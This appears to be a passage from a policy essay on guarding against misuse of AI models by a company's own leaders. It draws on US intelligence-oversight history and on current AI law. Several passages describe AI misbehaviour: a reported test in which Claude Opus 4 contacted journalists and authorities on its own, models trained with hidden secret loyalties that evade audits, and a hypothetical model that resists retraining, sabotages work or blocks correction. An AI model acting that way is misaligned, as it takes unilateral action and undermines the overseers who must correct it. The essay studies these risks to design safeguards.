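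Park could report to the state attorney general, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, such as Novak, the head of audit. A federal law of 2016 also lets her give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. But she would probably have no protection if she went to METR, and it's less clear whether she would have any if she went to Anthropic's trustees or the foundation that controls OpenAI. They might be the best people to receive a report about a chief executive, but they are neither public officials nor her colleagues.

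If she gave the story to a newspaper, Cole could fire her and the company could sue her. But she would face much less danger than Snowden did, because the Espionage Act protects defence secrets, not embarrassing company secrets.

The company could fill these gaps with a contractual promise not to punish anyone who reports, in good faith, a political search of customers' conversations, an attempt to plant a secret loyalty or an order to switch off logs. The promise should apply even if the conduct is legal, and it should expressly allow staff to report to the board, the trustees and any embedded evaluators. An independent body would need to decide disputes about reprisals, because otherwise Cole could dismiss Park for a supposed breach of confidentiality and keep the evidence secret.

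### When there are fewer witnesses

All these protections depend on somebody seeing the wrongdoing. The officer who complained about Ukraine had not heard the call but had spoken to officials who knew about it. If Cole's AI agents fetch the conversations, analyse them and write the summary, there may be no such officials.

Suppose an abuse requires the help of 20 employees, each with a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If AI agents reduce the number of employees needed to two, that chance falls to 19%. In reality, employees influence one another, and a colleague's sudden dismissal could frighten all of them. If it reduced each person's chance of reporting to 3%, the chance of at least one report would be only 46%, even with 20 employees. Automation and intimidation therefore make each other more effective at preventing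 reports.

Some people will still have evidence. Engineers maintain the systems that record what agents do, and Cole may need a person to approve unusual access. But these people are more likely to see a fragment, such as an unexplained query, than the whole plan. They need a channel for reporting suspicions without proof, and someone like Novak who can investigate.

AI agents could also report apparent wrongdoing. In 2025, Anthropic described tests in which its Claude Opus 4 model, given access to email and told to act boldly, sometimes wrote to journalists or the authorities about apparent fraud. Relying on such reports would be dangerous. An agent often has too little context to distinguish a crime from an audit or a test, and anyone could trick it by planting false documents. Thousands of agents could also file so many reports that the few important ones would be missed.

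Having agents report certain events, such as a search of customers by political office, to Novak and a committee of the board would be safer. People could then check each report before acting on it. Cole could still get around the system if he were able to train the agents not to report or to use a model that was never trained to report.

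## Logs, divided permissions and the power to refuse

Ms Park, the engineer who ran the search on behalf of Cole, the imaginary chief executive, can report it only after the model has read the legislators' conversations. Some safeguards act earlier, when somebody tries to use the system. A bank vault, for example, can have a camera that films everyone who enters and whose footage the manager cannot erase, a door that opens only when two employees turn their keys, and a guard who is allowed to refuse to let the manager in at midnight.

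A manager who knows about a security camera may decide not to steal, even though the camera cannot physically prevent the theft. A computer system can have similar limits: a log that its users cannot erase, actions that require two people, and staff or AI models that decline improper orders.

### NSA staff who searched for their partners

In September 2013 the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) sent Senator Chuck Grassley a letter listing every proven case since the start of 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Most of the 12 cases involved a spouse, a lover or a former partner. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and ended up collecting his calls. Over about five years, a man posted abroad targeted nine telephone numbers belonging to foreign women and listened to conversations. A serviceman searched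 a country's telephone numbers to help him learn its language.

Audits of searches exposed four of the cases. One serviceman looked up six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and auditors noticed four days later. Five others emerged from polygraph tests or the employees' own accounts, sometimes much later. One man admitted in 2011 to a search he made in 2004. The man who had listened to the women's calls came under investigation because a woman he was sleeping with suspected him and told a colleague.

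Seven of the 12 people retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them. The others received penalties ranging from a written reprimand to a loss of rank and two months on half pay. Investigators referred at least six cases to the Justice Department, but the letter mentions no prosecutions.

The auditors were probably missing some searches, because at least six of the twelve cases found in ten years came to light without an audit. Nobody knows how many people never confessed, so the small number of cases doesn't show that misuse was rare in an agency with tens of thousands of staff. The logs worked well when somebody read them promptly. The system also stopped the man who confessed in 2011 from looking up his own home number, because it belonged to an American, but it let him look up his foreign girlfriend's number.

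### The two-person rule after Snowden

Edward Snowden's job shows a weakness in relying on logs. He was a system administrator, and people in that role can reach almost everything on the computers they maintain. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) points out that organisations often read their logs only after an incident and administrators can often alter them.

In July 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule. An administrator could access or move important data only with another administrator present, and the agency would lock its server rooms so that only a pair could enter. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix (Schneier, *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, 2013). The armed forces apply the same principle to nuclear weapons so that one disturbed officer cannot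 launch a missile.

The rule was one of 40 security measures the NSA adopted after Snowden's disclosures. In June 2015 the agency told the intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked for an independent check, so the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the measures at four sites in 2016. The inspector general found that the NSA had fully carried out only two of them.

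The NSA had only partly put the two-person rule into effect, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites. The agency had also promised to reduce the number of people with administrators' powers, but it had not known how many there were, because it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count them. It made some of these people reapply for their powers and reported the resulting number as a reduction, but the number then kept growing. Officials had sometimes reported a measure as complete before writing up what they had done.

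The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after a serious breach and called its progress "a good news story". That is partly fair, since the agency had to change a huge network without interrupting its work. But according to the security company Sophos, another audit in 2018 found that the NSA still had not properly applied the two-person rule at data centres and equipment rooms. The agency fell short despite having plenty of money and a strong reason to succeed, so a similar promise from an AI company would mean little until an outsider had tested the controls.

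### Hoover and the Huston Plan

People can also limit misuse by refusing an order. The best-known refusal in American intelligence history came from an unlikely person, J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924.

In June 1970 President Nixon asked the heads of four intelligence agencies for better information on the protest movement. Their staff set out the options in a 43-page report, which falsely stated that the CIA had stopped opening mail. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, picked the most aggressive options. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the plan would have let the agencies monitor Americans' international communications, read their international mail, and break into dissenters' homes. It also called for more bugging and closer surveillance of students. Nixon approved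 it, and Huston sent it to the agencies on 23 July.

Hoover had objected from the start, and the FBI's objections appear in footnotes to each method in the report. The declassified parts otherwise consistently treat the existing restrictions as excessive, according to the National Security Archive (2020), a research organisation. When the approved plan arrived, Hoover went to the attorney general, John Mitchell, whom nobody had told about it. Hoover wrote that the FBI would carry out the plan if Mitchell directed it to, but would seek his specific authorisation each time it used a sensitive method. This would have made Mitchell responsible for each burglary. Mitchell advised Nixon to drop the plan, and the White House recalled it on 27 July.

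Hoover's motives were probably mixed. He had allowed burglaries for decades before restricting them in the mid-1960s, and in 1970 his agents were still running COINTELPRO. He feared exposure and disliked sharing his territory with other agencies. Even so, his objection helped persuade Nixon to withdraw a plan that included crimes. Nixon's approval of the plan later contributed to an article of impeachment.

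The agencies carried out parts of the plan anyway. The CIA kept opening mail, and the NSA's watch list of Americans grew until 1973. The FBI lowered the minimum age of its campus informants, which let it recruit more students. In March 1971 the heads of the CIA and the NSA urged Mitchell to relax the restrictions that Nixon had decided to keep.

Many more people obeyed improper orders than refused them. The CIA's mail opening, the NSA's collection of telegrams and COINTELPRO each lasted 15 years or more and needed many people to cooperate. Hoover could object because he had spent almost half a century building his own power and presidents were afraid to dismiss him, but a clerk who steamed open envelopes had no such protection.

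In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, declined to certify that the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme was lawful. The White House renewed it without his certification. Comey, the FBI's director and several other officials then prepared to resign, and President George W. Bush agreed to changes, though most of the programme continued. Like Hoover, Comey held a senior post and could embarrass a president by leaving or by insisting on a written order.

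### Why leaders are the hard case

Most controls on insiders are designed to catch subordinates. The 12 people in the NSA inspector's letter had no authorised reason for their searches, so an auditor could recognise them as misuse. But a leader can give subordinates an authorised reason. The NSA analysts who searched intercepted messages for the names on the watch list were following instructions, so their searches would have appeared in a log as ordinary work.

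*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) observes that insiders typically acquire more access than their role requires, and that some have authority over others. A chief executive can simply ask for extra access that an engineer would have to trick somebody into giving.

Suppose Cole's company logs every search of customers' conversations, requires two approvals and forbids political searches. The logs and the approval system could both work as designed without stopping Cole. He could grant his own office access by telling the IT department that he needed it for a product review. He could appoint the person who reads the logs or that person's manager. He could also change the policy so that studying how legislators use the assistant counted as research.

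The company can make this harder by applying the same limits to changes in the limits themselves. A change to who may search conversations could require the agreement of somebody Cole cannot dismiss and take effect only after a week. Cole might still get his way, but the directors and trustees would receive notice during that week.

Forethought recommends that an AI company's security be "robust against senior executives", both to prevent secret loyalties and to keep unauthorised people away from models without safeguards. Companies have little commercial reason to build this. Strong controls slow engineers down, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, and would restrain the same executives who would have to pay for them.

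### Logs that Cole cannot rewrite

A useful log of internal model use would record who gave each instruction, which model received it, what data the model opened and which safeguards were on. The log also has to stay intact if someone tries to change it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging and, for training data, storage that lets people add records but not alter them.

Another method is to give each record a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing a single letter changes the code. If each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, anyone who alters Tuesday's record has to recalculate every fingerprint from Tuesday onward. The company can send the latest fingerprint to its trustees each evening. If Cole's staff later rewrote the log, its fingerprints would no longer match the ones the trustees held.

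This reveals changes to a log, but not actions that the system never recorded. The logging therefore has to be part of the system that runs the models, so that a model cannot start work unless the log is running. Otherwise someone could ask to have logging switched off for one urgent project, leaving no record of what the models did.

Somebody also has to read the log. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish figures on their computing power, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well they oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators would monitor these figures. That would help the public judge whether anyone is watching the agents. But a company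 could report excellent supervision of its agents while nobody outside management looked at what the chief executive asked those agents to do.

Whoever reads the executives' logs should therefore work for the trustees or an independent committee of the board. The job would be manageable because executives and their offices give far fewer instructions than the whole company does. A complete log would also need safeguards, because it would contain trade secrets and employees' private questions. Cole could search it to find out who had asked a model about whistleblower law, so every search should leave a record that the trustees can see.

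### Shared approval for training and unfiltered models

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to training data and any decision to put a new model into service. Somebody independent should then check that the model in service is the one they approved. The company can use fingerprints for this too, calculating one for the approved model and regularly comparing it with the fingerprint of the model that customers or staff are using. A mismatch would show that somebody had swapped or altered the model.

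The check is much harder while a model is still in training, because the numbers that make up the model change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. The company could save a full record of each step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require an impractical amount of storage and consider the problem unsolved. For now, much of the protection would have to come from shared approval of the data and the training instructions.

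Who chooses the approver matters as much as the number of approvals. Suppose each of ten managers, deciding independently, has a 30% chance of approving an improper request from Cole. If the system assigns him one manager at random, he has a 30% chance of getting approval. If he can ask them one after another until somebody agrees, he has a 97% chance. The system should therefore choose the approver, and one refusal should block the request until an independent committee has seen it.

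The same rule could cover helpful-only models, which do not refuse harmful requests. Safety testers use these models routinely, so requiring approval for each question would be impractical. The company could instead approve a named tester for a stated project and let the permission expire after a few weeks. An executive who wanted the model for anything else would need a new approval from someone outside management.

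At least one approval for the most sensitive actions should come from a human whom Cole cannot replace. Companies will be tempted to let an AI agent act as the second person, since it is always available and costs little. The agent could catch mistakes, but it would be a poor check on Cole if he controlled how the company trained and instructed it. Two copies of the same model are also likely to make the same errors.

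### Looking for secret loyalties

If shared approval fails, a leader might give a model a secret loyalty. Auditors can look for one by questioning the model, examining its internal workings or searching its training data.

Recent results are discouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors using a set of standard tests from outside the model never found the model's secret loyalty when they did not know whom it served, and found it at most 17% of the time when they knew. Searching the training data worked better, although the samples were very small.

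*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader experiment that had more success. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country, flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained each model not to admit to the behaviour. They then gave an AI investigator a fixed budget for questioning each model and ten guesses at what the hidden behaviour was.

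When the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. These figures are averages over all 14 behaviours, some of which showed up in ordinary answers, so they may overstate how easy it would be to find a loyalty that seldom affects what a model does. The investigator also knew there was something to find. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do better.

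Researchers disagree about how much it helps to look inside a model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tests that only question a model are too weak for national security purposes, and that auditors should also examine its internal workings and training data. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools for examining internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best questioning tools. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence and the investigator failed to use it. The weaker results may therefore be due more to the investigator than to the tools, so the experiment doesn't settle the disagreement.

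An audit that detects a hidden loyalty 58% of the time would miss too many for a government to safely run its offices on the model. But Cole might well decide against planting one if he had a better than even chance of exposure. Repeated audits would increase his risk of exposure, particularly if different teams used different methods, since a second run of the same test is likely to miss the same things. The deterrent works only if the auditors report to someone other than Cole and can test the version his staff use as well as the public one.

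### Training models to refuse

As AI agents take over employees' work, they could also take over the role of refusing improper orders. Forethought recommends that companies train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Models that do AI research should also refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone get around security.

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants Claude to behave. In it, the company asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, remain accountable to institutions such as courts and a free press, and are acting openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some that it trains for specialised purposes.

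The late-2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, took a different approach. It ranked OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the businesses and individuals who use its models, and dealt with the worst abuses mainly through the company's promises, for instance that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Unlike a trained refusal, which could work even when nobody is watching, a promise restrains a company's leaders only if somebody enforces it.

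A model that reliably refused would be a stronger obstacle than a single official like Hoover. When one employee refuses an order, the boss can look for another who will obey. But every copy of a model has the same training, so if one copy refuses to search legislators' conversations for Cole, the others probably will too. If that shared training fails, though, all of the company's agents might obey.

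Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it, so Forethought wants several independent groups to test whether models do. Those tests should use the versions available to executives and include requests that appear to come from the company's leaders. A model may also fail to recognise misuse when it sees only part of a project. Cole's search is a small abuse compared with a coup, and a model that would refuse to help overthrow a government might still summarise the legislators' conversations.

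### Objections to models that refuse

The most obvious difficulty is that whoever trains a model can retrain it. Cole's company may also already have a helpful-only version that would not refuse him. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but argues they would still reduce the risk. Some, such as government oversight, are beyond one leader's control. Others would be harder to remove once they worked smoothly and staff understood the reasons for them. A leader who never sees an easy opportunity to seize power may also never seriously consider doing so.

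This is a reasonable argument for having the safeguards, but it also shows how much refusal depends on the other limits. The model's refusal only delays Cole if he can order its retraining alone, but it is a real obstacle if retraining requires two approvals and leaves a permanent record.

People also disagree about what counts as illegitimate. Huston believed that the danger to the country justified breaking the law. The Bush administration had legal opinions supporting its warrantless surveillance. A model that had to judge such cases would need to be given a position on constitutional questions that divide judges, and a company that chose the position would gain political influence. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that tests for political bias involve subjective judgements about what is neutral and can easily become politicised.

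Narrower rules would avoid much of this difficulty. A model doesn't need a theory of legitimate government to refuse to delete a log, hide a training run from auditors, or search customers' conversations by the political office they hold without a valid approval. These rules would miss some serious abuses, including some by people who follow every procedure, but people with different politics could agree on them and test whether the model obeyed.

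A model that overrules its owners could itself be dangerous. It might misinterpret a lawful request or accept a forged document as genuine. It might even treat an attempt to correct its faults as an abuse of power and block it. Hoover's career is a warning, because the independence that let him resist Nixon had also let him persecute Martin Luther King with little fear of dismissal.

A model that refuses a request could give its reasons and leave people to decide what happens next, or it could secretly sabotage the work or resist retraining. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to object openly but asks it not to deceive or sabotage its overseers or to resist being shut down or retrained. This reduces the danger of a model acting on its own judgement, but it also means Claude would not try to stop Anthropic's leaders from retraining it. Other people would have to stop them, and they would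 first need to know about the refusal. The company could automatically send the trustees a record of any executive's request that the model refused, and the trustees could then ask Cole what he had wanted.

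## What happens when wrongdoing is found

Suppose Ms Park, the engineer, reports the search of legislators' conversations, the head of audit confirms her account, and newspapers print the story. That exposure hurts Cole, the imaginary chief executive who ordered the search, only if it has consequences. Accountability means the person responsible loses a job, money or liberty. American intelligence officials have faced a great deal of exposure since 1975, but little accountability in court.

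### Prosecutions and pardons

The table lists the best-known criminal cases against officials who abused secret powers or concealed what they had done.

| Official | Charge | Outcome | Pardon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Helms, former CIA director | Failing to testify fully to Congress | No-contest plea in 1977, $2,000 fine and suspended sentence | None |
| Mark Felt and Edward Miller, former FBI officials | Conspiring to violate citizens' rights through break-ins | Guilty verdicts in 1980, fines of $5,000 and $3,500 | Ronald Reagan, 1981 |
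| Oliver North, White House aide | Obstructing Congress, destroying documents, accepting an illegal gift | Guilty verdict in 1989, later overturned | None |
| John Poindexter, national security adviser | Conspiracy, obstruction, false statements | Guilty verdict in 1990, later overturned | None |
| Robert McFarlane, Elliott Abrams and Alan Fiers, officials in Iran-Contra | Withholding information from Congress | Guilty pleas, probation | George H. W. Bush, 1992 |
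| Clair George, senior CIA officer | Lying to Congress | Guilty verdict in 1992 | George H. W. Bush, 1992 |
| Caspar Weinberger, former defence secretary, and Duane Clarridge, CIA officer | Perjury and false statements | No trial | George H. W. Bush, 1992 |
| Kevin Clinesmith, FBI lawyer | Making a false statement by altering an email | Guilty plea in 2020, probation in 2021 | None |

Only Felt and Miller faced charges for what they had done to citizens. Nearly everyone else on the list had deceived or obstructed somebody. Deception and obstruction are easier to prove, because a prosecutor needs little more than a transcript and a document that contradicts it. An official charged with the abuse itself can say that a superior approved it. In January 1977 the Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone for the CIA's 20 years of mail opening, partly because presidents might have authorised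 it.

The penalties were light. Helms's lawyer said his client would wear the conviction like a badge of honour, and retired CIA colleagues collected the money for his fine the same day. Clinesmith, the only official convicted over the surveillance of Carter Page, received 12 months' probation and 400 hours of community service.

Iran-Contra produced the most determined prosecution. Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel, charged 14 people and obtained 11 convictions, but only one defendant went to prison, for tax offences. Walsh also charged Oliver North with conspiracy over the secret operation itself, but dropped that charge because the administration would not release the classified documents needed for the trial.

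Appeals judges later overturned two of the convictions because of Congress's own investigation. Congress had given North and Poindexter immunity in return for televised testimony in 1987, and the judges ruled that this testimony might have influenced the witnesses at their trials. A committee that wanted Cole to testify about his search would face the same choice between hearing his account quickly and keeping a prosecution possible.

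President Bush issued his six pardons on 24 December 1992, 12 days before Weinberger's trial was due to start. Bush had been vice president during the affair, and what he knew might have come up at the trial. He said the six men had acted out of patriotism and complained that prosecutors were treating policy differences as crimes.

### Why the interrogation inquiries ended without charges

John Durham, a federal prosecutor, investigated the CIA's destruction of its interrogation videotapes and, from 2009, its treatment of 101 detainees. He brought no charges over the tapes. He opened full criminal investigations into two deaths in custody, but the Justice Department closed both in August 2012, saying the admissible evidence would not support a conviction.

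Attorney General Eric Holder had already ruled out prosecuting anyone who had followed the Justice Department's legal advice in good faith. This policy has a decent rationale, since officers would otherwise risk prison whenever a new administration disagreed with the old one's lawyers. But it also rewards leaders who obtain a favourable legal opinion before they act.

People the agency did not protect fared worse. A jury convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting an Afghan detainee who later died. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had discussed waterboarding on television, went to prison for revealing a colleague's identity to a reporter.

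Cole could also ask his company's lawyers for an opinion, but it would protect him less. The Justice Department would find it hard to prosecute people for relying on its own advice, but a company lawyer's opinion does not bind any prosecutor. The opinion might help Cole argue that he had acted in good faith, if he had told the lawyer everything.

### Why victims rarely won in court

People who suspect an agency has harmed them can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. To sue in federal court, they need standing, which means they must show a real injury of their own.

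In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. Some had begun travelling abroad to meet contacts in person because they feared surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue, because they had not shown that interception was "certainly impending" and the money they had spent avoiding it did not count as an injury. Since the surveillance was secret, hardly anyone could have met this test.

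The government had assured the justices that prosecutors would tell defendants if they used such surveillance against them. But prosecutors had not been doing so, and started only later that year. The challenge to the telephone-records programme went differently because Edward Snowden had leaked an order naming a company. The American Civil Liberties Union, as a customer of that company, could show that the NSA had collected its records, and it won in an appeals court in 2015.

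A plaintiff with standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the case cannot continue without that evidence, the judge dismisses it. Khaled el-Masri, a German whom the CIA had imprisoned by mistake, lost his American case this way, although newspapers around the world had reported his story. The Supreme Court established the privilege in 1953 in a case about a bomber crash. The accident report, which the government released decades later, described poor maintenance and contained few apparent secrets.

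Some victims did win judgments or settlements. In 1986 a judge awarded the Socialist Workers Party $264,000 for FBI break-ins and other abuses. In 2017 two psychologists who had designed the CIA's interrogation programme settled with former detainees and the family of a prisoner who had died. The psychologists were private contractors, and the Senate's published summary had already revealed many of the facts.

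Customers whose conversations Cole had searched would not face the state secrets privilege either. But they would still have to find out about the search, and their terms of service might require private arbitration. Congress could also grant immunity from their lawsuits, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance, which ended dozens of lawsuits.

### What exposure achieved without convictions

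Exposure still ended careers. James Angleton, whose counterintelligence staff had run the CIA's mail opening, lost his job within days of Seymour Hersh's story in December 1974. Poindexter resigned and North was dismissed on the day the administration admitted the diversion of money to the Nicaraguan rebels. But some careers recovered, and Abrams later held senior posts under George W. Bush and Donald Trump.

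The larger effects were on laws and habits. The permanent committees, the FISA court, the CIA's statutory inspector general and the end of the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records all followed the exposure of wrongdoing. At the FBI, the number of open domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to about 600 in September 1976. No conviction caused that fall, and it began before Attorney General Edward Levi issued new guidelines in 1976.

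One defense of this record is that stopping a practice matters more than jailing the people behind it. That is persuasive for an agency, which will outlive its director and has to obey the new law. It is less persuasive for a leader acting for his own benefit, who may care little about rules that will bind his successor.

### Statutes and executive orders

Reforms last longer when Congress writes them into law. President Ford banned assassination by executive order in 1976, and later presidents kept the ban. But no order has defined assassination, and successive administrations have decided that the ban does not cover killing terrorists or, in 2020, the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Levi's guidelines restricted FBI investigations of political groups, but Congress never passed the charter that would have made them law. Later attorneys general loosened them, and since 2008 agents have been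 able to open a preliminary inquiry called an assessment without any evidence of wrongdoing.

In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a secret Justice Department opinion which held that an executive order cannot limit a president, and that a president may depart from one without publicly changing it.

In 2009 Barack Obama banned torture by ordering all agencies to use only the interrogation methods in an army manual, and in 2015 Congress made this rule a statute. When Trump took office in 2017, he said that torture worked, and a draft order raised the possibility of reopening the CIA's secret prisons. He could have cancelled Obama's order in a day, but he needed Congress to repeal the statute.

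Statutes fail too. George W. Bush bypassed FISA, Trump ignored the requirement to notify Congress before removing inspectors general, and Section 702 expired because Congress did nothing. But breaking a statute gives opponents grounds to sue, and repealing one takes a public vote.

AI policy has already shown the difference between an executive order and a statute. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's statute, SB 53, was still in force in December 2026, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

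A company's internal policy is like an executive order in that the leader it is meant to restrain can often change it. SB 53 gives some of these policies legal force. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Cole could still rewrite the framework, but he could not legally abandon it in secret.

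### Who pays under AI law

Apart from the voluntary White House accord, the measures in force or under way in December 2026 nearly all target companies.

| | Who pays or must comply? | For what? | Possible penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developer | Missing documents or incident reports, misleading statements, breaking its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
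| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Amended version takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Provider of the model | Breaching its duties, withholding information or access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Company, sometimes executives | Unfair or deceptive practices | Court or agency orders, with fines for breaking them | Investigation open |
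| State attorneys general | OpenAI and its foundation | Breaking their agreements, charity law or consumer law | Court orders and, under some laws, fines | California investigation open |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Five AI companies and OpenAI's foundation | Unfair competition | Order to stop development | No ruling |

Only California's attorney general can seek the SB 53 penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company counts as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large company's annual revenue. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, but amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Citizens cannot sue under New York's law either, according to the New York State Senate's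 *S. 8828*. Illinois will require outside safety audits under a law that also takes effect in January 2027, according to MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the California and New York laws has an odd gap. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight"; and models that evade the control of their developer or user. If Cole directed a devastating cyberattack himself and supervised each step, he could argue that the definition didn't cover it because a human had been in charge. Legislators wrote it this way because they were worried about disobedient models and dangerous customers.

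The EU can impose much larger fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* says the Commission can fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. These powers depend on somebody noticing a problem. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

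*Article 101* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the Act's definition of a provider, which can be a "natural or legal person". But the provider of a company's model is normally the company, so its chief executive would not pay the fine. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market. Its preamble suggests that the Act may not cover a model used purely for internal processes, unless that use affects people's rights.

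### The investigations and the nonprofits' lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, is running the widest inquiry. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Unlike the letters from members of Congress, these demands can be enforced by the courts. But the president can now remove the commissioners at will, so the agency is unlikely to pursue an executive whom the president wants to protect.

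California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He and his Delaware counterpart have unusual power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. They can go to court to enforce the company's promises about its safety committee and to protect the charity's assets from misuse. No other leading AI company has a comparable arrangement with them.

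On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and names no executives as defendants (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

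These plaintiffs may have less trouble establishing standing than Amnesty did. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, but California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet that requirement by diverting its resources to counter an unfair practice. But a judge may be much more reluctant to halt an entire industry, and even a complete victory would not punish anyone for misusing an existing model.

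### What could reach Cole personally

None of the AI laws in the table penalises an executive personally for misusing an internal model. Consumer law comes closest. The FTC could treat Cole's search as a deceptive practice, and it can bring a case against an executive who took part in such a practice or controlled it. In 2022 it did this to James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of the alcohol-delivery company Drizly, after a data breach. The order requires him to set up a security programme at any future company he runs that collects data on more than a set number of people. The FTC usually cannot fine someone for a first deception, however, so Cole might only be ordered not to do it again.

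Charity law can be harsher. New York's attorney general sued Wayne LaPierre, who had run the National Rifle Association, for spending its money on himself. In 2024 a jury found him liable for $5.4 million, and a judge barred him from paid work at the association for ten years. A similar case against an OpenAI executive would be harder if the misuse happened in the commercial company and cost the foundation nothing.

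Company law also applies to Cole. Delaware's courts treat deliberately breaking the law as disloyalty to the company, even if it was profitable, and shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. They would first have to ask the board to act or show that it was too compromised to do so. They would also have to show what the search had cost the company, and any damages would go to the company, not the legislators.

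Securities law offers another route at companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does. Executives who knowingly mislead investors can go to prison. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, was sentenced to more than 11 years for defrauding investors, although the jury acquitted her of defrauding patients. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also ask a court to ban someone from running a public company. But this route would work only if Cole had deceived investors.

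Bank regulators can act more directly, by banning people from the industry. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, a federal regulator fined the former chief executive, John Stumpf, $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. No American regulator can ban anyone from the AI industry.

### Crimes already on the books

Ordinary criminal law covers many of the gravest cases, so a special AI offence would add little to those cases. A chief executive who made a biological weapon, broke into a government network or organised an armed seizure of power would commit a serious federal crime, whether or not he used a model to do it.

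The law is weaker where a leader misuses access he already has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the main computer-crime statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. Cole could make the same argument about his customers' conversations. Another federal statute protects stored messages but exempts access the service provider authorises.

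A company could weaken this defence by denying its chief executive all access to conversations, instead of only forbidding political searches. If Cole then bypassed the restriction, he would look more like an intruder than an employee with bad motives. A secret loyalty raises a similar problem, because no federal statute mentions one. If Cole sold the model to the government while describing it as neutral, prosecutors could charge him with fraud. A takeover by manipulation would be harder to prosecute than an armed one, because seditious conspiracy requires a plan to use force.

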